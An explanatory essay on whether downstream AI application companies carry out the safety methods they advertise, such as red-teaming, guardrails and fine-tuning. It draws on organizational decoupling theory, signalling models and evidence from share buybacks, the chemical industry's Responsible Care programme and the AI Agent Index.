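# Do downstream AI companies practice the safety methods they advertise?

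## What application companies claim, and what doing it would involve

A downstream AI company sells a product that runs on a model it did not train from scratch. The product may answer customers' complaints, tutor schoolchildren or phone patients after a hospital stay. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is called the upstream developer.

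Many downstream companies publicly claim that their products are safe, or that they have used a named safety method on them. They take much of their vocabulary from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. A buyer who reads that a product is "aligned" or "red-teamed" can seldom see what the company did to make it so.

The term "downstream" has no settled definition. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) applies it to anyone who modifies another developer's model, which excludes firms that use a model unchanged. Here the term also covers those firms, since they can still advertise safety methods. It also includes companies that fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone may download. Companies that train frontier models are included only for comparison.

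### How a product is assembled

The company first needs a model. It can rent one through an API, an interface that sends text to machines run by the upstream developer or a cloud host and returns the model's answer, or it can download open weights and run them itself. This choice largely determines what safety work the company can do, because only a company that holds the weights can examine the model's internals or alter them directly. Williams and colleagues note that the upstream developer then has less oversight of the changes.

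Fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller dataset, is optional. It typically costs under 1% as much as the original training, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. The model a company starts from may already be someone else's fine-tuned version. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,859 applications from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and traced 2,275 chains in which each model was a fine-tuned version of the one before. A company at the end of such a chain may be several steps away from whoever did the original safety training. Only 2,008 of the applications listed the models they used.

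The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In a simple example from *Position is Power* (2025), the upstream developer instructs the model to act as a helpful assistant, and the application company instructs it to provide healthy recipes. The upstream developer's rules take precedence over the company's, and the company's over the user's. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that none of these parties can fully see the constraints the others have set.

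Many products also look up documents before they answer. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes how Fin, a customer-service agent, does this. Software screens the customer's message for requests that Fin should not answer, rewrites it to make searching easier, and searches help articles, past conversations and other approved sources. The model drafts an answer from the search results. A last check compares the draft with the question and the sources. If a safety check fails at any stage, Fin passes the customer to a person. The screening and the last check are guardrails, which are filters or rules that sit outside the model.

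After release, staff can monitor conversations, review the ones the filters flag, and adjust prompts. Customers also have some control. Teachers who use SchoolAI, a classroom platform, write instructions for the activities their pupils see, and business customers set many of the limits on what their agents may do.

Control and knowledge are therefore split between companies. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that system providers depend on model providers' assurances about how the model behaves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three model families. Its companion page, *Further Details*, concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility in such layered products.

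### The advertised methods and the records they leave

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. A company that has done this has a dataset of comparisons, written instructions for the raters, records of their pay, the reward model and logs of the training runs.

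Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that replaces much of the human comparison with a written list of principles. Engineers prompt the model to criticize and rewrite its own answers using the principles, train it on the rewritten answers, and then have a model compare answers, as human raters do in RLHF. This process leaves records of the principles, the drafts and rewrites, the model's comparisons and the training runs.

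Both methods change a model's weights. A company that only rents a closed model cannot train its weights, so any RLHF it advertises can only be the upstream developer's work, unless the developer also sells it a training service.

Far more companies can do safety fine-tuning. Staff collect requests that the product should refuse or handle with care, write the answers they want, continue the model's training on these pairs, and test it before and after. This should leave behind a dataset, a training job and two sets of test results. Fine-tuning for another purpose does not count, though a vendor's page can easily blur the two. Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* describes a model, Apex 2.0, that Intercom post-trained (trained further after the initial large run) on its own production data and trained to reduce hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. That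 training targets accuracy and would not by itself teach a model to handle a suicidal customer.

Guardrails are simpler to build, and one company has described the process fairly concretely. In Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, two employees of MagicSchool, an AI platform for schools, explain how the company built a filter for signs of self-harm and distress. The team reviewed past conversations, wrote a prompt that has a small Claude model judge each student message, then tested and revised the prompt a few times. The employees report a threefold cut in false alarms, on a service that checks 8 to 10 million messages a month. Such work produces successive versions of the prompt, a set of labeled messages, filter settings and counts of flagged messages. The interview, which Anthropic published to promote its own model, doesn't include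 the figure parents would want first, which is how many dangerous messages the filter misses.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find faults before users do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which reports on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, gives the fullest description of the routine. It analyzes an attack by the system under test, the person the testers imitate, the steps they take, the weakness that lets the steps succeed, and the harm that could follow. The person imitated may be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. Salesforce, the business-software company, gives the example of a user who mistypes a client's name and gets a problematic result. Microsoft's red team finds the faults, and separate product teams repair them. A company that has red-teamed its product should therefore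 have dated test logs with version numbers, a list of findings, evidence of repairs, and a record of staff time or a contractor's bill.

The term "red-teaming" can refer to an afternoon's work by two engineers or a three-month campaign by outside specialists. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while another participant compared it to moderating online content. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 works on the subject and notes that some publish the testers' full instructions, while others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

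Grounding means giving the model retrieved documents and requiring its answer to be based on them, as in the Fin sequence. To do this, a company needs a maintained collection of documents, software that searches it, and some check that the answer follows from what the search returned. The company can also keep a log of the passages used for each answer and a test set of questions with known answers.

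### Inherited, process and outcome claims

Safety claims differ in whose work they refer to, and one trust page often mixes several kinds. SchoolAI's *Transparent, teacher-controlled AI* says that its AI providers employ "large safety teams dedicated to reducing bias in their models". This is an inherited claim, which rests on the upstream developer's work. The company also says that it runs adversarial evaluations on every response before a student sees it. This is a process claim, a statement that the company itself did something. MagicSchool makes both kinds of claim. It says that each model has "its own built-in safeguards", and that the company adds filters suited to schools and runs daily evaluations.

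An outcome claim concerns how the product behaves. Intercom calls Fin "the highest-performing and safest AI Agent in customer service" and reports that Apex 2.0 produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than its predecessor. The second claim is more exact, but without a starting rate, a buyer can't tell whether hallucinations fell from 10 per hundred answers to 8.35 or from 1 to 0.835.

Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* goes further than most by making claims about both the testing process and its results. The company, which sells agents that telephone patients, says licensed clinicians made more than 725,000 test calls and graded the responses on a scale from correct to fatal. It also claims 99.95% drug-safety accuracy, or one error in 2,000, but does not state which test produced that figure. It presents the underlying model as its own without naming any model it started from, so it is unclear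 from its account whether it counts as a downstream company.

A claim of any type can fail because nobody did the work. A company may invent the work outright, or it may describe a plan in words that sound like current practice. Under a heading about rigorous safety testing through red-teaming, SchoolAI writes that it actively conducts adversarial testing and, a few lines later, that it is still hiring a dedicated red team. Both statements can be true if other staff run the current tests, but a school that took the heading to mean SchoolAI already had a dedicated team would have been wrong when the company wrote it.

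In other cases companies do the testing they describe, but it does not cover the product they sell. Salesforce's *5 Ways To Build Trustworthy AI Agents* reports that the company tested its agents with over 8,000 adversarial inputs before launching its agent platform, Agentforce. Each customer's administrators then choose the topics, actions and instructions for their own agent, which may differ a good deal from the agents Salesforce tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that weaknesses found by testing only the model may not carry over to the finished system, and that testers who ignore the system's filters and databases will likely miss others.

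A company can also do the work it advertises, on the right product, without the work achieving its purpose. Before its new filter, MagicSchool used ready-made moderation services, and its product manager recalls fighting both false alarms and missed cases. "We moderate student messages" would have been true throughout that period as a claim about process. A parent who took it as a claim about outcomes, believing that the software catches the messages that matter, would have relied on it too much.

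### One sentence from a trust page

Consider an invented sentence of a common kind:

> "Built on industry-leading aligned models, red-teamed by experts and protected by multi-layered guardrails, our assistant gives your customers safe, hallucination-free answers grounded in your own content."

Most phrases in the invented sentence closely resemble ones in the published statements above. In *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents*, Decagon likewise promises systems at every phase of a conversation to keep the customer's AI "grounded, safe, and trustworthy". Some organizations are more careful. Khan Academy lists red-teaming and moderation among the measures for its tutoring AI, and warns in the same place that errors, even in mathematics, and inappropriate content remain possible. The invented sentence makes six claims and includes no such warning.

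| Words | Type | What would make them true | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built on industry-leading aligned models" | Inherited | The product uses the models in question, their developers gave those versions safety training, and the company's own changes have not undone it | Usage logs with model versions; the developer's test reports; the company's tests after its changes |
| "red-teamed by experts" | Process | People with relevant skill attacked the finished product, and staff repaired and retested what they found | Dated test logs, product versions, findings, repairs |
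| "protected by multi-layered guardrails" | Process | At least two separate checks run on every customer's traffic | Filter settings, counts of blocked messages, error rates |
| "grounded in your own content" | Process and outcome | The software retrieves the customer's documents, and the answers keep to them | Retrieval logs; a sample of answers that staff compared with the sources |
| "safe" | Outcome | The company names the harms it means and a tolerable rate, and the product stays below it | A definition, a test set, results |
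| "hallucination-free" | Outcome | No answer to any question contains an invention | No finite set of tests is enough |

Intercom's trust page for Fin lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Intercom itself, and the product switches among them automatically. If a vendor with that arrangement says it builds on aligned models, that has to be true of every model it uses, including each new version. If the vendor fine-tunes a model, it also has to make sure the safety training still works, because fine-tuning can weaken it unintentionally.

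Testing a sample of answers can't show that an assistant is "hallucination-free". If the assistant invents something in a proportion *p* of its answers, the chance of finding no inventions in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 answers without an invention, the rate could still be one in 1,000, or about 1,000 inventions a month for an assistant that gives a million answers in that time. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask, but companies often write their own. A company could defend the claim "fewer than one invention per 1,000 answers, on these questions, in this version", and a buyer with the same questions could repeat the test.

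## Why organizations adopt safety language without the practice: theory and evidence from older industries

A company can publish the invented sentence without holding any of the records listed above. Organizational researchers call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice. They have studied it since the 1970s, first in schools and later in factories and large listed companies.

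The forum post *Beware safety-washing*, which was online by February 2023, defines "safety-washing" as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when that is false. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the post illustrates with hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the environment's sake and saved on laundry. A similar piece called "Safetywashing" had already appeared on the forum LessWrong. *Beware safety-washing* is about companies that develop powerful AI, and its examples include choosing a convenient definition of safety and publicizing a safety team that has little power.

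"Safety-washing" implies that somebody is misleading somebody. "Decoupling" does not, and researchers disagree about how often such gaps are deliberate.

### Structure for the sake of legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt departments, programs and written procedures partly because the people they depend on consider them proper. The usual explanation was that these structures coordinate the work, but fieldwork had long suggested otherwise, because people often ignored the procedures. Meyer and Rowan use the word "myth" for a widely shared belief that some technique or profession is the rational means to an end, which people hold whether or not anyone has checked. A firm with no safety department looks negligent to insurers, courts and its own workers. "No Smoking" signs protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody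 enforces them.

According to this theory, outsiders more readily trust and fund an organization that describes itself in approved terms. Meyer and Rowan write that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services."

Organizations depart from their approved rules because the rules are general and the work is particular, because following them costs money and sometimes gets in the way, and because different audiences want incompatible things. Close inspection would document these departures, so managers leave the work to the judgment of professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, because a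 stable relationship suits them better than constant inspection. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence. They do not regard it as fraud, because employees who believe in the official picture often try hard, out of public view, to make the work succeed.

The theory fits some organizations better than others. Meyer and Rowan place them on a range from producers whose output buyers can easily judge to organizations such as schools, whose output is hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school failed to educate a particular graduate.

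Different qualities of an AI product fall at different points on that line. A buyer soon learns how fast an assistant answers and what it costs. It is harder to tell whether the assistant would mishandle the one conversation in ten thousand that involves a suicidal user, much as it is hard to tell whether a school educates its students. If Meyer and Rowan are right, application companies are likely to manage speed and price closely, and their practice is likely to differ most from their claims on rare harms.

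### Why companies converge on the same words

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They distinguish coercive, mimetic and normative processes. An invented company shows how each might work. Its twelve people sell clinics an assistant that answers patients' questions and runs on a rented model.

Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations that a company depends on. For example, a hospital group might ask in a procurement questionnaire whether the company red-teams its AI systems, yes or no. Answering "no" could end the sale. If an engineer once spent an afternoon trying to break the product, the company can answer "yes", which is misleading but not quite false. An investor who asks the same question before a funding round exerts the same kind of pressure.

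Mimetic adoption means taking up a practice, or just its vocabulary, because respected peers use it. DiMaggio and Powell link it to ambiguous goals and poorly understood technology. Nobody at the twelve-person company knows which tests would catch the failures that matter in a clinic, so the founders read the trust pages of larger competitors and write a similar one.

Normative pressure comes through professions. Security officers and machine-learning engineers share training, reading and former employers, and they bring to their jobs a sense of what a responsible company does. With this kind of pressure, a company may acquire safety skills along with the language of safety.

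These processes should leave different traces. Wording adopted under pressure from large buyers should appear soon after those buyers add a question, and it should use their terms. Wording copied from prominent competitors should appear after theirs and include their odd phrases. Professional norms should appear after particular people join the company.

All three forces can also spread real practice. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, lists them as reasons why a voluntary program might work. Member companies can shame a laggard in front of its peers, take on new values, and learn what works when they meet about a shared standard.

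### Doing the work without getting the result

Meyer and Rowan described a gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that attention to this gap has obscured a more common and more consequential one, between means and ends. In means-ends decoupling, an organization carries out its policy, but the policy does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell connect the shift toward this kind of decoupling with growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organizations to align their practices with their policies. Where the link between means and ends is unclear, they expect efforts to monitor the work to make internal structures more complex, keep the organization in permanent reform, and divert resources from its core goals.

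Suppose the hospital group now asks for proof. The company hires a contractor to run 500 standard attack prompts, mostly about weapons and insults. Engineers fix the failures and file a dated report. The process claim "we red-team our assistant" is now true, and the company has records of the work. But none of the prompts involves a patient who misremembers a dose, so the clinics may be no safer than before.

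A stricter standard doesn't necessarily solve this. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) comments on an article by Frank Wijen that describes a trade-off between compliance and achievement in sustainability standards. Uniform rules make it easier to get adopters to comply, but they work poorly in a field where causes are complex and conditions vary. A hospital group that requires every vendor to use the same 500 prompts can compare vendors, but those prompts may not measure what matters.

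### Muddling, aspiration and signalling

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, dispute the assumption that senior managers decide to decouple policy from practice. They studied 17 multinational corporations in seven industries and conducted 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. They grouped the firms in twos and threes by industry and size. Each group contained at least one firm that carried out its social-responsibility policy and one that did so only partly or hardly at all.

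The researchers compared outsiders' ratings of companies with those of a rating agency that had better data, to find out where firms could most easily hide inaction. Outsiders consistently rated banking and food companies too generously, but they were well informed about chemical companies, whose emissions figures are public. The researchers also scored how much outsiders agreed on what companies in each industry owed society, and how much managers within each firm agreed.

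When outsiders could not see inside an organization, managers deliberately chose whether to put its stated policies into practice, depending on whether they thought complying was in their interest. Gaps between policy and practice also appeared without anyone planning them when outsiders made conflicting demands, depending on whether managers agreed with one another. The method identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. With 17 cases, it can suggest how gaps arise but can't show how common each kind is.

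Suppose an AI vendor's sales staff promise every customer two layers of guardrails. One product team runs both, but another has switched off the output filter because a large client complained about refusals. This muddling makes the promise false for that client's users, though nobody intended to deceive them.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend a different kind of gap between words and practice, which they call aspirational talk. They argue that announcing an ideal before living up to it can help bring the practice about, because employees and critics can then hold the company to its word. SchoolAI's page can be read this way, since it described rigorous red-teaming while the company was still hiring a dedicated team. Meyer and Rowan had also considered promises of reform, but thought them only a partial solution, because a company that promises a proper structure in the future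 admits that its present one is inadequate.

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, employers cannot observe ability, but education takes able people less effort. Education can then sort applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful. If the model is applied to AI vendors, buyers interpret a safety claim knowing what a company would have to do or spend to make it falsely. Safety signalling, which means making safety claims for their effect on customers, investors or regulators, may therefore be informative or empty, depending on how difficult or expensive it is to make false claims.

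The accounts overlap, and one company can fit several at once. They differ in what else a researcher should find.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Buyers who reward the wording also avoid checking it | Buyers routinely ask for test logs and drop vendors that have none |
| Imitation | Wording spreads from prominent firms, fastest where nobody knows which methods work | Each firm's wording stays close to what it does |
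| Means-ends decoupling | Stricter checks produce more safety work and no fewer failures | Failures fall as the checked work increases |
| Muddling through | Practice differs between teams in one company, most where managers disagree | Leaders know of the gap and keep it |
| Aspirational talk | Firms that claim early close the gap sooner than similar firms that kept quiet | The gap lasts for years |
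| Signalling | Buyers discount a claim once firms can make it cheaply without the practice | Buyers go on rewarding claims that are often empty |

### When a signal separates companies

Spence's reasoning gives an exact condition. Let *b* be what a company gains if buyers believe that it does the safety work. Let *c*₁ be the cost of sending the signal for a company that does the work, and *c*₂ the cost for one that does not. The signal separates the two kinds only if

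*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂.

If *b* is larger than both costs, every company sends the signal, so buyers learn nothing from it. If *b* is smaller than both, no company sends it.

A company that doesn't do the work spends *w* to produce the claim and risks losing *L* if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is *q*, its expected cost is *c*₂ = *w* + *qL*. Faking is profitable as long as *q* is below (*b* − *w*)/*L*.

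Suppose a safety page brings in $200,000 of profit and costs $1,000 to write, and an established vendor would lose $2 million if it were caught not following the practices the page describes. Faking the practices stops being profitable on average once the chance of being caught passes about 10%. For a start-up with only $300,000 to lose, the threshold is about 66%. The same level of scrutiny can therefore deter a large company from faking but not a small one.

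Requiring evidence makes safety claims harder to support for companies that don't do the work. A company that red-teams already has logs and only needs to tidy them up, while one that doesn't must forge the logs or run the tests. If it runs them, the requirement has changed its conduct, which may be better than distinguishing it from companies that already test. A flat certification fee neither distinguishes the two kinds of company nor changes their conduct, since it costs both the same and mainly keeps out those that are short of money.

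Honest disclosure can also cost more than it brings in. A company that tests its product will find faults, and if it publishes an error rate while its rivals publish none, it may lose sales to them. In that case *c*₁ exceeds *b*, and the company with the best evidence has a reason not to publish it.

### How copying destroys information

Bayes' rule shows what happens to a buyer's beliefs when the condition fails. Suppose the buyer thinks that 40% of vendors really red-team their products. At first, 90% of those vendors use the term on their websites, as do 30% of the others. After reading the term on a vendor's page, the buyer should believe that the vendor does the work with probability

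(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%.

Then the wording spreads. Now 95% of the vendors that red-team use it, and 90% of those that don't:

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92 ≈ 41%.

The buyer's estimate is almost back at 40%, although no vendor has stopped red-teaming. It fell because the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the practice exists than if it does not, dropped from 3 (0.90/0.30) to about 1.06 (0.95/0.90).

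The absence of the term also becomes weaker evidence that a vendor doesn't do the work. In the early period, a vendor that did not use the term had about a 9% chance of doing the work. Later the chance is 25%, and buyers can seldom use this evidence because only 8% of vendors don't use the term.

Buyers can also overestimate the evidence on a page with many safety phrases by treating each phrase as independent. Five independent phrases, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a buyer's belief that the vendor practices what it advertises from 40% to over 99%. But if vendors copy all five as a block from the same competitor, the block is no stronger evidence than one phrase, and the belief should rise only to 67%.

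Vendors that copy safety language may also adopt the practice. If the share of vendors that red-team rose from 40% to 60% as the wording spread, a buyer who read a vendor's wording should be about 61% confident that the vendor red-teams. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the higher share, and the wording adds about one percentage point.

Crilly and colleagues studied 17 corporations and looked at four policies that companies can easily adopt without changing anything else. All 17 firms mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, published ethical codes, and reported their performance at least partly under a common international guideline. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge on responsible business whose members monitor themselves. Yet the researchers rated only seven firms as consistent in carrying out their policies, five as partly consistent,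 and five as low in consistency. The four policies would not have helped anyone tell these groups apart, and the one firm outside the Global Compact was among the seven. Because the researchers chose firms for contrast, these counts are weak evidence about industry as a whole.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Measuring decoupling across many companies requires a record of what each company promised and a count of what it then did. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) uses share buybacks, which provide both. A board approves a plan to buy a stated number of the company's own shares, and investors usually welcome the news because the plan suggests confidence and would return cash to them. But the plan sets no date, and managers can buy a small fraction of the shares or none.

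Westphal and Zajac's study covers 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after adopting a plan, they bought an average of 9% a year of the shares available under it. Other companies that shared a director with the one under study and had adopted plans within the past five years had left an average of about 59% of the announced shares unbought.

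Companies bought less where the chief executive had more power over the board. The study measured this power by relative tenure, the number of directors appointed after the chief executive, whether one person was both chief executive and board chair, and directors' shareholdings. Companies also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of companies that had neglected their own plans, and this link was stronger under powerful chief executives. Directors can apparently pass on the knowledge that a company may announce a plan without carrying it out, so companies can copy the inaction as well as the announcement.

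The effects are modest. An increase of about one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly rate, which averaged 9 percent. Companies whose directors came from firms that had bought nothing bought about two percentage points less than those whose directors came from firms that had bought everything. An unfinished buyback is also weak evidence of bad faith on its own, since a plan permits purchases without requiring them. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and share performance, which makes the pattern harder to explain by finances alone.

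Investors did not punish the gap, although the signalling model suggests they would. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined long-term incentive plans for chief executives, which were supposed to tie pay to shareholders' interests. Using data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, it found that share prices could rise when companies adopted plans, even if they never put them into effect. Such plans also made more substantive reforms less likely. According to the 2001 study, companies had granted nothing under 54% of the plans. *Beware safety-washing* warns that a company which gets credit for a label has less reason to do the work, and something like this happened with the incentive plans.

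Professional investors also did little to make companies follow through. In two of the four models in the 2001 study, companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds and banks, carried out less of their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac suggest that large holdings are hard to sell, and that such owners may care about the formal signs of good governance. A hospital procurement office that needs a completed form for its files may likewise care about the formal signs of safety.

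### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for targets for reducing waste but did not specify how large the reductions should be. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and when King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

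King and Lenox could measure what followed because US law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

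Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms, and they polluted more than others in the same industry. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility only with itself over time. An effect is harder to detect this way, because only the few companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the program. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

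Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, but that total alone is not evidence that Responsible Care caused the decline. Improvement sped up among non-members after 1990, while members improved at about their earlier rate.

Several things could weaken the finding. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They may have run out of cheap improvements sooner. The program also covers more than toxic releases, and members could have done better on emergency planning or transport safety, which the study did not measure. The models explain little of the year-to-year variation in improvement.

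King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Members looked alike to outsiders, so a company could use the program's name to hide its poor performance. They contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute could turn to a government regulator with the power to shut down a plant.

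Responsible Care later changed. In the *Duke Chronicle*'s *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the program replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Someone who believes in aspirational talk could argue that the program's language eventually led members to change their practices. If so, the change took more than a decade, and public criticism probably helped.

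### What outside checks changed

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is the natural comparison. To be certified, a facility needs an outside auditor to confirm that it has the required system of policies, responsibilities and reviews. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not set limits on pollution.

Two 2005 studies by Potoski and Prakash found that US facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, complied better with environmental regulation and reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The results held after a statistical correction for the fact that facilities choose whether to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash described the standard as having a "weak sword" because auditors check each facility but the public does not see their findings. These audits still appear to have done more than Responsible Care's early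 reliance on self-assessment.

Even when certified facilities perform well on average, some may be decoupling the standard from their practice. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than those that had implemented it poorly. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of facility it is dealing with. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India showed that auditors' incentives also matter.

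In 2010, Short and Toffel studied when companies sincerely intend to police themselves. They followed US industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise where regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. The last result is a problem for voluntary programs, because the companies that most need to change are less likely to follow through.

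Apart from the experiment in India, these studies are observational. Companies decided for themselves whether to adopt a plan, join a program or seek a certificate, and statistical corrections for that choice are reliable only if their assumptions hold. The contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 also comes from studies with different samples and methods. Still, the results are consistent with the separation condition, because empty promises were more common where exposure was unlikely.

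### From factories to software

King and Lenox could test a safety program only because the law had already forced companies to publish their emissions. They say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. It would also be hard for AI applications, because there is no public register of comparable scope for their harmful answers and no agreed unit for comparing the harm of a wrong dose with that of a missed sign of self-harm. Outsiders may therefore find it harder than they did in the chemical industry to detect when companies' results fall short of their safety claims.

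Customers can test software more easily than a chemical plant, because they can put a thousand questions to an assistant but cannot run the plant to see what it emits. This makes false claims about outcomes, such as a stated error rate, more likely to be exposed. Testing is much less useful for checking claims about process, because a good answer does not show whether the company red-teamed the product or happened to choose a model that already behaved well.

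Software also changes faster. A factory that installs a scrubber to clean its exhaust gases still has it the following year, but an application company may red-team its product in March and switch to a new model in April. Its claim about red-teaming is then still truthful, but it describes a product the company no longer sells. The older theories mostly explain why organizations create or tolerate gaps between what they say and what they do. Here, a gap can also open when a supplier updates its model and the company does nothing.

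Safety claims are also harder to check when one company develops a model and another builds products on it. The chemical companies that signed up to Responsible Care ran their own plants, so policy and practice belonged to the same organization. An AI application company may repeat its model developer's safety claim in good faith, and even a thorough inspection of the application company's own offices would not show whether the claim was true.

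Most of the companies in these studies were large, so some findings may not apply to start-ups. A chief executive's power over an independent board matters little where the founders run the company and control its board. Muddling through, as Crilly and colleagues describe it, depends on having enough units and managers for disagreement to arise, so it should be more common at a vendor with many product teams than at the twelve-person company. The small company is under more pressure to imitate others and has less reputation to lose. Researchers have begun to interview employees of AI firms with decoupling theory in mind, which is a more direct test than drawing inferences from studies of factories.

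Neither the 54% of incentive plans that companies left unused nor the 9% of available shares they bought each year is a sensible estimate of how many AI vendors skip the red-teaming they advertise. Both figures depend on the rules and rewards of American corporate finance in those decades. The 40% in the calculation above was only an assumption.

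## What public documents disclose

AI application companies do not file anything like the emissions reports that King and Lenox relied on, so a buyer has to start with what the vendor chooses to publish. This is usually trust pages, help articles and policies, and only occasionally test reports. The AI Agent Index records how much these documents disclose about 30 agents, products that carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating sales records with little supervision.

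### How researchers built the index

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone could use without programming. Each product also had to draw wide public interest, or come from a company that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognized group of major AI developers. The index therefore omits specialized products, such as agents that phone patients or tutor children, where a false safety claim could do a good deal of harm.

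Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. They used only public information and did not test the products, although they opened accounts where they could to look at the interfaces. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every agent to keep the standard consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed the thing does not exist.

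The companies had from December 12, 2025 to January 11, 2026 to correct their entries, a period that included the year-end holidays. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments, so most companies neither confirmed nor disputed the blanks.

### What the entries contain

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment to limit the damage it can do), the risks the company evaluated, its internal test results, testing by outsiders, benchmark scores, rewards or channels for people who report security flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries in these eight fields, or 56%. They found nothing for about 8% of entries in the other 37 fields, such as price, features and legal ownership.

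A blank under "known incidents" may mean that nothing went wrong, and that field accounts for 22 of the 135 blanks. Excluding it changes little, because 113 of the remaining 210 entries (54%) are still blank.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the companies disclosed no internal safety results. For 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. For 15, the companies cited a safety framework, a company-wide document such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard that sets out how the company intends to manage risks. Even if the company is sincere, such a framework may contain no evidence about a particular product.

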